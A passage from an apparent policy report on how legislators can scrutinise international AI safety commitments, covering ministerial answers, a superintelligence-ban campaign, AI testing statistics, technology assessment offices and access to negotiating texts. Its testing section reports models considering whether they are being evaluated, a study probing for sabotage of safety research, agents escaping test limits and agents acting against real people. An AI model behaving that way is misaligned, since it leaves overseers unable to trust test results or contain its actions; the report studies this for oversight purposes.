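- a **fact**, if the minister supplied information without any aim.

| Date of answer | Subject of the written question | What the minister gave |
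|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2025 | Effect on the UK's reputation of not signing in Paris | General aim: to balance opportunity with security |
| 1 July 2025 | Merits of an international AI safety agency based in the UK | General aim: international cooperation on safety |
| 14 January 2026 | Legal status of the US technology deal | Fact: it is not legally binding |
| 17 March 2026 | Steps to strengthen AI partnerships | General aim, with a list of forums |
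| 23 March 2026 | Plans for more collaboration with like-minded countries | General aim: to explore opportunities |
| 28 September 2026 | Talks on regulating superintelligent AI | General aim: safeguards and cooperation |

Asked whether the department had assessed the idea of a safety agency, the minister described the size and reputation of the AI Security Institute and did not mention an assessment. The answer of 23 March was mainly about investment figures and a forthcoming fund. Both answers are on the UK Parliament's record.

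The last question in the table came from Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a former Conservative minister (not the Lord Goldsmith who chairs the treaty committee). He asked what discussions the government was holding with others about an international regulatory approach to the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office, acknowledged "serious risks" from AI's advancing capabilities, then listed the UK's regulatory approach at home, the AI Security Institute's contacts and the network of institutes that Britain chairs. According to the UK Parliament's record, he did not use the word "superintelligent" or say whether any such discussions were taking place.

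The oral replies were much the same. The UK Parliament's record of the June exchange shows eight follow-up questions. Two, on small businesses and the meaning of AI sovereignty, were mainly about domestic policy. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered five of the other six with a general aim.

The reply to Lord Clement-Jones's question about ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention came closest to stating a position. Lloyd, the minister, gave no date, but she defended the convention as flexible, a feature legislators had criticised, and as consistent with Britain's reliance on sector regulators. Her reply suggests the government would try to comply without a new general AI law.

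The totals are ten general aims, one fact, one partial position and no instructions. Broad questions are partly to blame, because asking what steps a government is taking invites a list. But a precise question did no better. Shortly before the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, the Bishop of Leicester asked whether Britain was pressing other governments for common standards on content provenance, which would help people tell real material from synthetic. Lloyd could have answered yes or no, but she referred to the Online Safety Act and to sharing best practice at the UN.

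The need to protect a negotiating position explains some of these answers, but not why the March 2025 answer left out a reason that journalists already had, or why the January 2026 answer left out a suspension that the other government already knew about. The previous Conservative government also gave vague answers. In June 2023 a Conservative minister replied to a Lords question about a global agreement on advanced AI that the government was cooperating "both bilaterally and multilaterally", according to the UK Parliament's record. Three years later his Labour successor opened the June exchange by citing bilateral programmes and multilateral collaboration.

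Members would probably learn more by asking about finished events and checkable facts. Ministers would find it harder to respond with a general aim if asked "Is the memorandum in operation today?" than if asked about its legal status. The same is true of "Did the UK delegation propose or oppose any wording on testing at New Delhi?", because the talks are over.

Committees can also press ministers harder than individual members can. The UK Parliament's transcript shows the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioning Narayan in person soon after he returned from the New Delhi summit. On 4 September 2026 the Commons science committee wrote to ask him for an update after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). If a minister's written reply is evasive, a committee can hold a hearing and question the minister on the same point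 for an hour.

### Seventy signatures and no vote

In September 2026 some members tried to press the government collectively. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who also chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence in Britain. The bill would also require the government to seek an international agreement aimed at a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

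Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and included fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter. Goldsmith of Richmond Park signed it and tabled his written question on the day it was dated.

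The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The answer Goldsmith received seventeen days later gave no sign that the government's position on the international agreement had changed. Peers had made the same request before, including on 8 January, when one urged the government to champion an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence, as Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks* records. On 26 January the government replied to another question that the definition and feasibility of superintelligence remained under debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

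The campaign had grown from individual speeches to a letter from roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, but the government's position had not visibly changed. The signatories had little leverage over Burnham. Sobel had introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law but does not secure government time to pass it. The senators who warned Clinton about the Kyoto protocol in 1997 also used a resolution with no legal force, but they would have had a vote on the treaty later. The British letter concerned an agreement that did not exist, and the government did not need the signatories' votes to stay out of one.

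It is too early to call the letter a failure. It was aimed at the G20 presidency, which runs through 2027, and former ministers may be able to persuade colleagues in private. The first place to look for an effect is the British G20 agenda. If superintelligence appears there, researchers would still have to separate the letter's influence from that of other governments and AI companies' own warnings.

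### The case for flexible instruments

Governments can reasonably defend non-binding texts. In a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States valued them for recording shared understandings and advancing cooperation with few procedural requirements. This argument is stronger for AI. The EU had to amend its AI Act within two years, and the Council of Europe's convention had still not taken effect more than two years after its adoption. Institutes that need to compare tests of a new model cannot wait that long. If every memorandum needed a vote, governments would sign fewer, and some useful cooperation would not happen.

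Flexibility also has a drawback. It let the United States suspend its technology deal with Britain 88 days after signing it, although the memorandum had provided for up to 180 days' notice before either side ended it. The need for speed is a reason not to require legislators' approval, but a much weaker reason not to tell them what the government wants, which takes a few pages and delays nobody. On 3 July 2026 three Dutch ministers submitted their international AI strategy to the lower house, according to the Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026). A strategy is broader than a negotiating position, but it gives members something to compare with what ministers later sign. On trade, an earlier British government did more, publishing its objectives before talks with the United States and Japan began and holding open briefings for members, according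 to an answer published on Parallel Parliament.

A duty to register significant non-binding instruments would fix a real but limited problem. Members would know that a text exists, which department is responsible and what legal basis it has. If the duty covered changes of status, they would also have learned of the December suspension without having to guess which question to ask. Researchers could count AI commitments and check later whether governments had kept them.

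Registration would come too late for legislators to change a text, as it does in the United States, and would not give them a vote. It would miss oral understandings unless the law required someone to write them down. The Case-Zablocki Act requires this for binding agreements, but apparently not for non-binding ones. Registration would also miss refusals to sign and promises from domestic companies. Any exemption for defence and intelligence could cover some of the most important exchanges between AI institutes.

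A register would be more useful if it included an entry when talks open, with a short statement of the government's aim. The American definition already includes instruments still under negotiation, although the duty to report begins at signature. It would also help to give opposition members of a committee the right to demand a text, as the senator did over El Salvador. Neither change would require ministers to reveal a fallback position.

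Governments could respond by making their commitments even less formal, using press statements or joint fact sheets, much as American negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in the Paris climate agreement. A sensible law would therefore define the duty by a text's likely effects, as the American rule does, and let someone other than the minister decide whether the text is significant.

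## What technical capacity legislators need to judge AI safety commitments

A register would list existing AI commitments, but members would still have to judge whether a particular commitment makes anyone test a model or keeps a dangerous one off the market. Careful reading is enough for some of that work, but the rest requires knowledge of how AI tests work, which few legislators have and most could leave to their staff.

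### Reading a promise to hold back dangerous models

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers had signed. Each developer promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to assess whether its models had crossed them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds.

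The White House accord of September 2026 is newer than the Seoul text but vaguer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", and Basu mentions no danger threshold. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, likewise describes a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Seoul text is therefore better to practise on. Suppose a minister tells a committee that the Seoul text protects the public.

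Committee members need to know which capabilities the developers measure. The shared text refers only to "severe risks", so they have to look in each company's own policy, where the usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They should also find out whether a test measures what a model can do or what it tends to do. A model may be able to break into a bank's computers but never try unless asked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested tendencies by having four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looking for attempts to sabotage safety research. A model that passes such a test could still be very good at designing a weapon for someone who wants one.

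**How good is the test?** Suppose testers ask a model to carry out an attack 20 times and it always fails. A model that succeeds in 14 per cent of attempts would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the testers cannot confidently rule out a success rate that high. After 300 straight failures, the highest rate they cannot rule out falls to about 1 per cent. At that rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Testers may also miss an ability that a more patient attacker would find, because they prompt the model badly or give it too few tools.

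Legislators need to know who sets the threshold in a safety commitment. Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its model has crossed it. A company that later raises its threshold has arguably not broken its promise, because the shared text contains no number or description to hold it to.

According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the US administration does not plan to publish the framework that covers which models the government reviews, and at what thresholds, under the voluntary scheme that followed the June 2026 presidential order. Advocates have asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

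Companies also decide what access testers get. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites a *Financial Times* report. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. A government spokesperson replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Both statements can be true, so a committee should ask about a named model, not the relationship in general. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

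The tester also has to be able to use its access. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A minister who cited AISI's testing in September could have been describing work that had partly stopped.

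The Seoul commitment "not to develop or deploy" a model that crosses a risk threshold requires much less than the phrase suggests. The company must hold the model back only if it cannot find adequate safeguards, and it judges their adequacy itself. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic tested a powerful new model under its own scaling policy and then released it in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Many people would call this a responsible decision, and it may be what the Seoul signatories had in mind, but a legislator who expected that nobody could use the model would have misunderstood the commitment.

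#### When the model suspects a test

The hardest thing to judge is what a test cannot show, even when testers have good access and do everything right. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

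This matters because a safety test is meant to predict what a model will do in ordinary use, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently when it doesn't. If the institute had carried out 500 runs, the model would have mentioned the possibility of a test in all but 20 of them. Good behaviour in all 20 would still be compatible with misbehaviour in up to 14 per cent of cases, as in the earlier example.

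The finding is easy to overstate, because a model's reasoning can raise the possibility of a test without this changing what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a more direct measure of whether awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic's automated review of its own audits classified awareness of being tested as having shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that the company gave almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

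The figures of 96 and 43 per cent both describe "test awareness" in the same model but mean different things. A minister could quote either to alarm or reassure a committee. The committee would learn more by asking whether the model behaved differently in the runs where it suspected a test, and what the testers did to make the test more realistic. Testers have known for some time that models can recognise tests. Souly and colleagues had already found that the models in their study could tell tests from real use when prompted to.

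### What members need and what others can do for them

Most of the questions above are about who decides, on what evidence and with what consequences, and legislators ask such questions all the time. Very few require members to understand how a neural network works.

| What the committee wants to know | What members need | What staff or advisers can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which capability the developer measures | A view on which harms matter most to the public | A list of what each developer tests and leaves out |
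| How good the test is | The habit of asking how many attempts, and by whom | A check of the statistics and of how hard the testers tried |
| Who set the threshold | A view on how much risk is acceptable | A comparison between developers, and with last year's version |
| What access the tester had | Readiness to press a minister about a named model | A record of which models the government's institute has tested, and when |
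| What follows if a model crosses the threshold | Knowledge of their own powers over law and money | Draft questions or amendments that attach a consequence |
| What the test cannot show | An understanding that a clean result is not proof of safety | A close reading of technical reports, with the gaps marked |

Legislators cannot leave it to advisers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Whether a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack is too high depends on how bad the attack would be, what the public gains from the model and who bears the harm. An adviser can estimate some of these, but has no mandate to weigh them on voters' behalf.

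Judging AI safety commitments depends partly on remembering earlier versions of them, such as what a developer's threshold was two versions ago. Elected members are badly placed to do this. *Ruimte voor een deskundige Tweede Kamer* (2025), a report by the Dutch government's scientific advisory council (WRR), finds that members of the lower house serve for shorter and shorter periods, and that those in the many small party groups have little chance to specialise. The task will usually have to fall to a permanent official.

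Some of the work is easier than it looks. Judging from the post, cheema had no special access to Anthropic's model and found the gap by closely reading the company's published report. A parliamentary researcher could learn to do the same with a few weeks of training, though checking whether a test was well designed takes more experience.

### What European parliaments have

In early 2026 COSAC, the conference of the EU parliaments' European affairs committees, asked its members how they get adequate analysis when an EU proposal is unusually complex or important. It received 36 replies, including one from the European Parliament (COSAC, 2026). Austria, Ireland and Spain each sent one reply for both chambers. Respondents could choose several answers.

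| How they handle complex proposals | Replies out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Ask their government or its mission in Brussels for explanatory material | 29 |
| Consult outside experts, such as academics or interested parties | 21 |
| Assign the proposal to specialised staff or advisers | 11 |
| Take no special approach | 3 |

The most popular source is therefore the executive, whose position the parliament is supposed to examine. Asking the government is reasonable, since it often knows the issue best and its explanation is free. But a parliament needs something to compare that explanation with, and at least eight of the 29 did not also choose outside experts.

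The figure of eleven understates parliaments' general expertise. Sixteen replies reported a dedicated internal team that analyses legislative proposals, and thirteen reported analysis by committee secretariats or legal services. But only nine parliaments said they follow changes to a proposal in the Council's working groups after sending an opinion on it. Most of the text takes shape there, so an expert who reads only the Commission's original version will soon be analysing an outdated text.

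COSAC also asked about AI, though mostly about parliaments' own use of it. Ten parliaments had a dedicated AI team, and fifteen had given the responsibility to an existing department. These teams and departments mainly help their parliament use AI tools and write guidelines for that use. Twelve advise members or committees on AI-related issues, which is closer to what a committee would need to judge safety commitments. Seven parliaments had trained both members and staff on AI, and eighteen had trained only staff. A course on using a chatbot safely would count towards those totals, so they are weak evidence that anyone can understand a model's test report.

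### Technology assessment offices

Several legislatures have a technology assessment body, which gives them independent analysis of science and technology. These bodies differ a good deal in who does the analysis.

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has 13 permanent staff (Bennett, *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, 2026). They write briefings, put members in touch with researchers and answer confidential enquiries. POST's *What we do* lists subjects from health and the environment to housing and computing, so the staff can give AI only part of their time. Germany's Bundestag pays a research institute in Karlsruhe about €2 million a year to run its equivalent office, TAB. The European Parliament has a panel of members who commission studies from outside researchers.

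France relies more on the politicians. Its parliamentary office, OPECST, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, advised by a council of 24 scientists, and the members write the reports themselves with the help of a small staff. Two senators and a deputy wrote its 2024 report on AI. This takes more of the members' time, but it gives parliament a few people who can question a minister without prepared questions.

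The US Congress has the largest technical capacity today. The Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that grew to more than 100 people.

The British government has far more expertise of its own. It gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023. AISI says on its website that it has recruited over 30 technical staff. That figure is undated and so a minimum, but it is more than twice POST's entire staff, and AISI works only on AI. Parliament can benefit from some of this work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) summarises in accessible terms the institute's first public overview of what the most advanced systems can do, based on two years of tests. But AISI is part of a government department, so a committee that wants to know whether the government negotiated badly over testing can't rely on AISI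 for the answer.

#### The office that Congress closed

The best-known body of this kind, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), no longer exists. Congress created it in 1972, and by the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, chose its studies.

Two of those studies dealt with problems very like those of AI testing. In 1983 OTA reviewed the evidence on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. The same year, OTA studied President Reagan's plan for a missile defence system and warned that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, so the system might fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. Learning that no available test could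 show whether the system would work was more useful to members than a confident guess.

The Republican majority elected in 1994 ended OTA's funding in 1995 as part of cutting Congress's own budget. Critics said that other agencies did similar work and that OTA's reports, which could take two years, often arrived after the votes. Some supporters of the missile plan had also come to see the office as partisan, despite its balanced board. The law that created OTA is still in force. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted $6 million to revive the office, but negotiators dropped the money from the final budget.

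It is hard to measure what technology assessment offices achieve. Bennett credits POST with an impact on parliament, and the lie-detector case looks like influence, though unions and civil liberties groups wanted the same law. Both examples concern domestic work, so neither is evidence that such an office has ever changed what a government asked for abroad. OTA's history suggests that slow advice is politically dangerous for the people who give it, and international AI talks move much faster than Congress did in the 1980s.

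### Two academics in six weeks

The lower house of the Dutch parliament has been trying a quicker approach. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de rapporteur* (2025), this is because the Commission's impact assessments contain too little information about particular countries, and the Dutch government's own assessments often arrive too late for members to use.

Under the new scheme, a committee that expects an EU proposal to have large effects on the Netherlands can ask for a scientific assessment. A partnership between the house and six national science organisations finds two independent academics, who have six weeks to complete it. Two members follow the work but have no say over its content. The academics fill in a standard form that sets their own observations beside the Commission's and the government's assessments. Its questions cover whether the law would achieve its aims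 in the Netherlands, whom it would affect and whether Dutch agencies could carry it out.

The committee on climate policy agreed to the first pilot, on an EU climate target, in September 2025. The house planned more pilots up to March 2026 and then an evaluation, after which the European affairs committee would decide whether to keep the scheme. Digital policy lagged behind, since none of the three members who were rapporteurs on science assessments in 2025 worked for the digital committee, according to Tweede Kamer's *Staat van de Kamer 2025* (2026).

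The AI Omnibus shows how useful this could have been. Two academics who started when the government sent parliament its own assessment, on 12 December 2025, would have finished on 23 January, seven weeks before the ambassadors adopted the Council's position. The lower house's fundamental rights committee gave its opinion only after that decision. According to the Tweede Kamer, the digital committee requested the opinion only on 25 February and received it 36 days later, so an earlier request could have produced it in time. Eerste Kamer papers show that the two chambers' rapporteurs on the file spoke to academics later still, on 28 April, and also met campaigners, regulators and business.

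The form would need some changes for AI. Its first part draws on a Commission impact assessment, which the AI Omnibus lacked. The form also has no question about what the government might ask for in the negotiations, or about what a test can show. Most of the form would not apply to a summit declaration or a memorandum between institutes.

### Legislators oversee defence and medicine without being experts

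A sceptic could say that legislators don't need this technical capacity. They approve budgets for submarines they could not design and write laws on medicines whose chemistry they don't understand, and few people think every health committee needs a pharmacologist.

Legislators oversee medicines and defence without being experts in either, which is a good reason not to send them on courses in machine learning. But they manage in those fields because other institutions with legal powers do the technical work for them. A company cannot sell a new medicine in Britain without a licence from the regulator, which sees the trial data and can refuse. Researchers have also spent decades agreeing on how to run a drug trial and what counts as success. In defence, national auditors have a legal right to see the ministry's books.

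AI has few regulators with legal powers to compel access, and AISI has no such powers. Developers set most of the safety thresholds, and testers are still working out how to test a model that may detect it is being tested. If a government created a strong regulator with compulsory access, committees could reasonably manage with less expertise of their own, much as health committees do. Until then, part of the regulator's job goes undone unless committees do it.

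A sceptic's stronger objection is that money spent on experts is wasted if a minister can ignore them without consequence. Lorvania's science committee had capable staff and understood the draft perfectly, but it was ignored. Expertise should therefore come with some power to use it, and a committee that can't have both might do better to win the right to see drafts than to hire experts.

### Who pays the adviser

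Legislatures short of staff can turn to outside experts, but many AI experts work for companies that make models or groups that campaign about them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows who advised congressional offices on AI. In Britain, a campaign group published the parliamentarians' letter on superintelligence. AI companies have at least as much interest in what legislators believe, and much more money. Even AISI recruits from these companies, and it advertises on its website that it has senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

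None of this makes the advice wrong. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it, and people who build it know things that outsiders do not. A committee that refused to hear from either would have very few witnesses. The danger depends on the question. If an adviser misreports how many times testers ran a test, a rival can check the document and correct the error. It is much harder to catch an adviser who presents a threshold as obviously too strict or too lax, because members may not notice that they have accepted a judgement about risk.

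POST was first funded by donations from outside Parliament. According to the encyclopedia entry *Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, even money from bodies as respected as the Royal Society slightly weakened its perceived independence. In 2000 both Houses made POST permanent and decided that only Parliament would fund it. On a smaller scale, a committee can help protect the independence of its advice by paying its regular advisers from public funds, making them declare past and present funding, and taking evidence on thresholds from at least two people who disagree.

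### A minimum team for one committee

Judging by the skills table, a legislature would need two full-time staff. One should have run or audited AI evaluations and be able to read a developer's technical report critically. The other should know how negotiations work and follow drafts through the Council, the summits and the institutes, so that the first always has the current text. A budget equal to a third post would pay for a few short assessments a year from outside academics, on the Dutch model.

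The whole team would cost roughly $1 million a year, judging by OTA's spending. OTA spent about $157,000 a year for each permanent employee in the mid-1990s, including offices, contractors and printing. That is about $340,000 today, because US consumer prices have a little more than doubled. The estimate is probably high, since the Bundestag's entire technology assessment office costs about €2 million. The main risk to it is that people who can evaluate frontier models could earn far more at AI companies and might not stay.

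That is still a lot for one committee to ask for. The Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, reports that its trial of extra analysts between September 2022 and December 2023 added ten full-time posts to support the whole chamber. Smaller parliaments could share a team between committees, which would also suit talks that involve several ministries.

Preparing for the 2027 Geneva summit would be a sensible first task. The team could mark every promise in the New Delhi declaration that depends on a test, and draft a page of questions for the minister while officials are still writing the government's negotiating instructions. One question should be what test result, on which model, would have led the government's own institute to advise against a release.

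## What information legislators need and whether they can get it

A committee with good staff can ask what test result would have led the government's institute to advise against a release, but it cannot check the answer without seeing the results. It has the same problem with a minister's account of the negotiations. To check what they are told, members need three kinds of information, each held by different people.

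| Information | Who holds it | Why they keep it secret | What a legislator cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating texts and instructions | The executive | Other governments would learn its fallback position | Whether the government asked for what it told parliament, and whether a better deal was on offer |
| Security assessments | Intelligence agencies | Enemies could learn their sources and methods, and foreign partners forbid sharing | Whether a danger is serious enough to justify a commitment, an exemption or the money |
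| Model test results | Developers and AI institutes | Trade secrets, and details that would help someone misuse the model | Whether a safety commitment has changed what anyone does |

In the earlier testing-rule example, members who see only the final rule of 5 cannot tell that the foreign partner would also have accepted 3.5, the members' ideal.

How long secrecy is justified also depends on the information. A government has reason to hide its fallback position until the talks end, but after that secrecy mostly protects the minister. Instructions for getting dangerous help from an AI model may stay dangerous for years.

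### Legal rights to negotiating texts

On paper, the European Parliament has a strong right to information. Under Article 218(10) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, it must be "immediately and fully informed at all stages of the procedure" when the EU makes an international agreement. The Court of Justice has twice annulled Council decisions for breaching this duty. Both decisions concerned agreements that let the EU's naval force hand suspected pirates to an African state for trial.

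In the first case, on Mauritius, the Council told Parliament about its decision more than three months after taking it (Peers 2014). In the second, on Tanzania, the Council argued that the agreement was purely foreign policy and did not need Parliament's consent (CML CMI Database). The Court agreed that consent was not needed but annulled the decision because the Council had not kept Parliament informed. A summary of the ruling, *Parliament v Council C-263/14*, describes the duty to inform Parliament as covering both the negotiation and the conclusion of agreements.

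The right to information therefore does not depend on having a vote. In the Mauritius case, *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that Parliament cannot scrutinise foreign policy, or object that the Council has used the wrong legal basis, if it does not know what is happening. Although the Council lost twice, the Court kept both agreements in force because ending them at once would have disrupted the trials.

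The article covered the Council of Europe's AI convention, so members of the European Parliament had a right to follow the Commission's talks even though no legislator could enter the drafting group. It does not cover summit declarations, because they are not agreements in the legal sense. In 2016 the Court ruled that the Commission needed the Council's approval before signing a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland. The ruling protected the governments but gave Parliament no matching right. A separate 2010 framework agreement with the Commission lets Parliament see draft negotiating directives and texts in confidence. In a text on revising the agreement, the European Parliament (2026) notes that a joint assessment found that some provisions needed updating to give full effect to Parliament's powers.

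#### Germany's "finite half-life"

The most useful ruling for national parliaments comes from Germany. In early 2011 the euro countries were designing a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism. They worked quickly and partly outside the normal EU procedures, as governments do in much of their AI diplomacy. The Bundestag, Germany's lower house, kept asking for papers that newspapers had already described.

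The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 19 June 2012* (2012) sets out the government's replies to requests for information. The finance ministry said one document was only a compilation of internal working papers. An official added that the fund was an international instrument, not an EU project. The finance minister thought oral reports were enough for meetings of the euro group. In February the Bundestag's EU committee, in which the governing parties had a majority, unanimously asked for earlier and more detailed information. In March the chancellor said the situation changed daily, so she could offer only information with a "finite half-life". The Dutch state secretary made almost the same argument to her Senate about the AI Omnibus fifteen years later. Fox News' *German court backs lawmakers input on euro crisis* reports that the opposition Greens got details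 of the fund from their sister party in Austria.

The Greens took the government to court and won. The judges found that the government should have forwarded a Commission text it had by 21 February 2011 and the draft treaty of 6 April, and should have told the Bundestag about a plan for a "competitiveness pact" before presenting it in public.

Under the ruling, the government must inform the Bundestag early enough for it to consider the matter in depth and prepare an opinion before the government makes any declaration with outward effect. This requirement is similar to the timing test. The government must provide more information when a matter is complex or cuts deeply into the legislature's powers. The duty to inform also covers separate treaties that are closely tied to EU law.

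The court also protected a confidential core of government, so the Bundestag has no right to information until ministers have finished forming their own view. During the November 2023 dispute over foundation models, an argument between ministries in Berlin would have fallen inside that core. The joint position Germany then took with France and Italy arguably fell outside it, because Germany was telling other governments what it wanted from a pending EU law. The Bundestag should have heard about it first. The ruling probably doesn't apply to a G7 statement or a memorandum between AI institutes, because these are too far from EU law.

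#### Finland and the United Kingdom

Finland's constitution requires the government to send parliament, without delay, any EU proposal on a subject that parliament would normally decide. The prime minister must brief members before and after summits of EU leaders. The foreign affairs committee can also demand reports on foreign and security policy outside the EU, so of these cases, Finland's parliamentary scrutiny is the most likely to cover a non-binding text on AI. Finnish committees meet in private. The committee decides how confidential an international matter should be after hearing the government's opinion, whereas in most countries the executive decides.

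British members of Parliament have no legal right to see a draft treaty. The 21 sitting days begin only after signature. Ministers have shared more than the law requires on some trade talks, but as a matter of policy, which a later government can change. The House of Commons can order ministers to produce papers by passing a motion called a humble address. In December 2018 it found ministers in contempt for withholding the full legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and ministers published the advice the next day. The government had no majority at the time, and a government with a comfortable majority can usually defeat such a motion.

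#### Where intelligence is involved

Rights to negotiating texts do not extend to security assessments, as a ruling by the same German court illustrates. A Bundestag inquiry into American surveillance wanted the list of search terms that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked German intelligence to use. In 2016 the court let the government withhold the list because handing it over without American consent could have damaged cooperation between the agencies. The government had instead let an investigator it had chosen read the list.

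Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient gets the originator's permission before passing it on. If AI institutes exchange national security findings on the same terms, a parliament with strong rights to information from its own government could still learn nothing about an ally's findings.

### Positions that the Council does not record

A legal right to documents helps legislators only if someone has written down the relevant facts. The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In 2017 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry into the Council's working parties and Coreper. Her staff inspected the files on three finished laws, including the EU's data protection regulation.

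They found that some documents named the governments that had taken a position, while others referred only to unidentified "delegations". A court had ruled that the public could learn which governments had proposed amendments, but Coreper decided in 2014 that the ruling did not oblige the Council to record names. Officials would record them when it seemed "appropriate". O'Reilly said that the failure to systematically record positions was maladministration, and that national parliaments need this information to oversee their governments.

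The inquiry also covered the marking "LIMITE", which keeps a document off the Council's website and bars recipients from passing it on. Officials put it on the working documents for all three laws almost automatically. Yet when people requested the 321 restricted documents on the data protection regulation during the negotiations, the Council released 310 in full. About 97 per cent therefore did not need the restriction, at least by the time they were requested.

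The Council missed the three-month deadline for replying to the Ombudsman's recommendations, and she took the matter to the European Parliament. Her findings date from 2018, and practice has since improved in some respects. But a member who wants to know whether a minister argued for stronger testing rules in a working party may still find no official record. The best evidence would then be the minister's instructions, which the government holds.

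### Four attempts at confidential access

Executives often offer a compromise, in which a few people see the secret material on condition that they do not repeat it.

| Arrangement | Who was admitted | What they could take away | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading rooms for TTIP, a planned EU–US trade agreement, 2015–16 | Members of the European Parliament, then of national parliaments | Handwritten notes, but no copies | No chance to consult outside experts on the text; a large leak in May 2016 |
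| US trade advisers, since 1974 | Several hundred people with security clearance, mostly from business | Knowledge they could use to advise the government but not publish | Business dominated, and for a time had better access than congressional staff |
| US Senate Arms Control Observer Group, from 1985 | About a dozen senators from both parties | Classified briefings they could discuss with other senators in private | It faded in the 1990s, and the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 |
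| UK Intelligence and Security Committee, since 1994 | Nine members of the two Houses, whom the prime minister nominates | Secret evidence, and a public report with parts removed | Ministers can withhold evidence and the prime minister can delay reports |

The TTIP reading rooms opened after political pressure. In October 2015 Norbert Lammert, the president of the Bundestag, warned that it would not approve an agreement if it had been unable to follow the negotiations. A few months later, its members could read the combined EU and American drafts in a room at the economics ministry, in two-hour sessions and without their phones. The text was in English and highly technical. A member who suspected that a clause would weaken food standards could not show it to a food lawyer or tell voters what it contained. In May 2016 Greenpeace published 248 pages of the drafts, and members could then discuss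 in public what some of them had already read in private. The talks stalled later that year for other reasons, so the leak did not obviously cause the deal to fail.

Trade advisers in the United States, by contrast, have had early access and real influence. In 2014 the *Washington Post* counted 566 of them, 85 per cent from companies and trade associations. In 2012 Senator Ron Wyden complained that business advisers could read proposals for the Trans-Pacific Partnership while his own cleared staff could not. Senator Barbara Boxer recalled in 2015 that when she went to read the text, a guard told her she could take notes but had to leave them behind. A trade law passed that year improved access for members and their staff, and required the president to publish an agreement 60 days before signing it.

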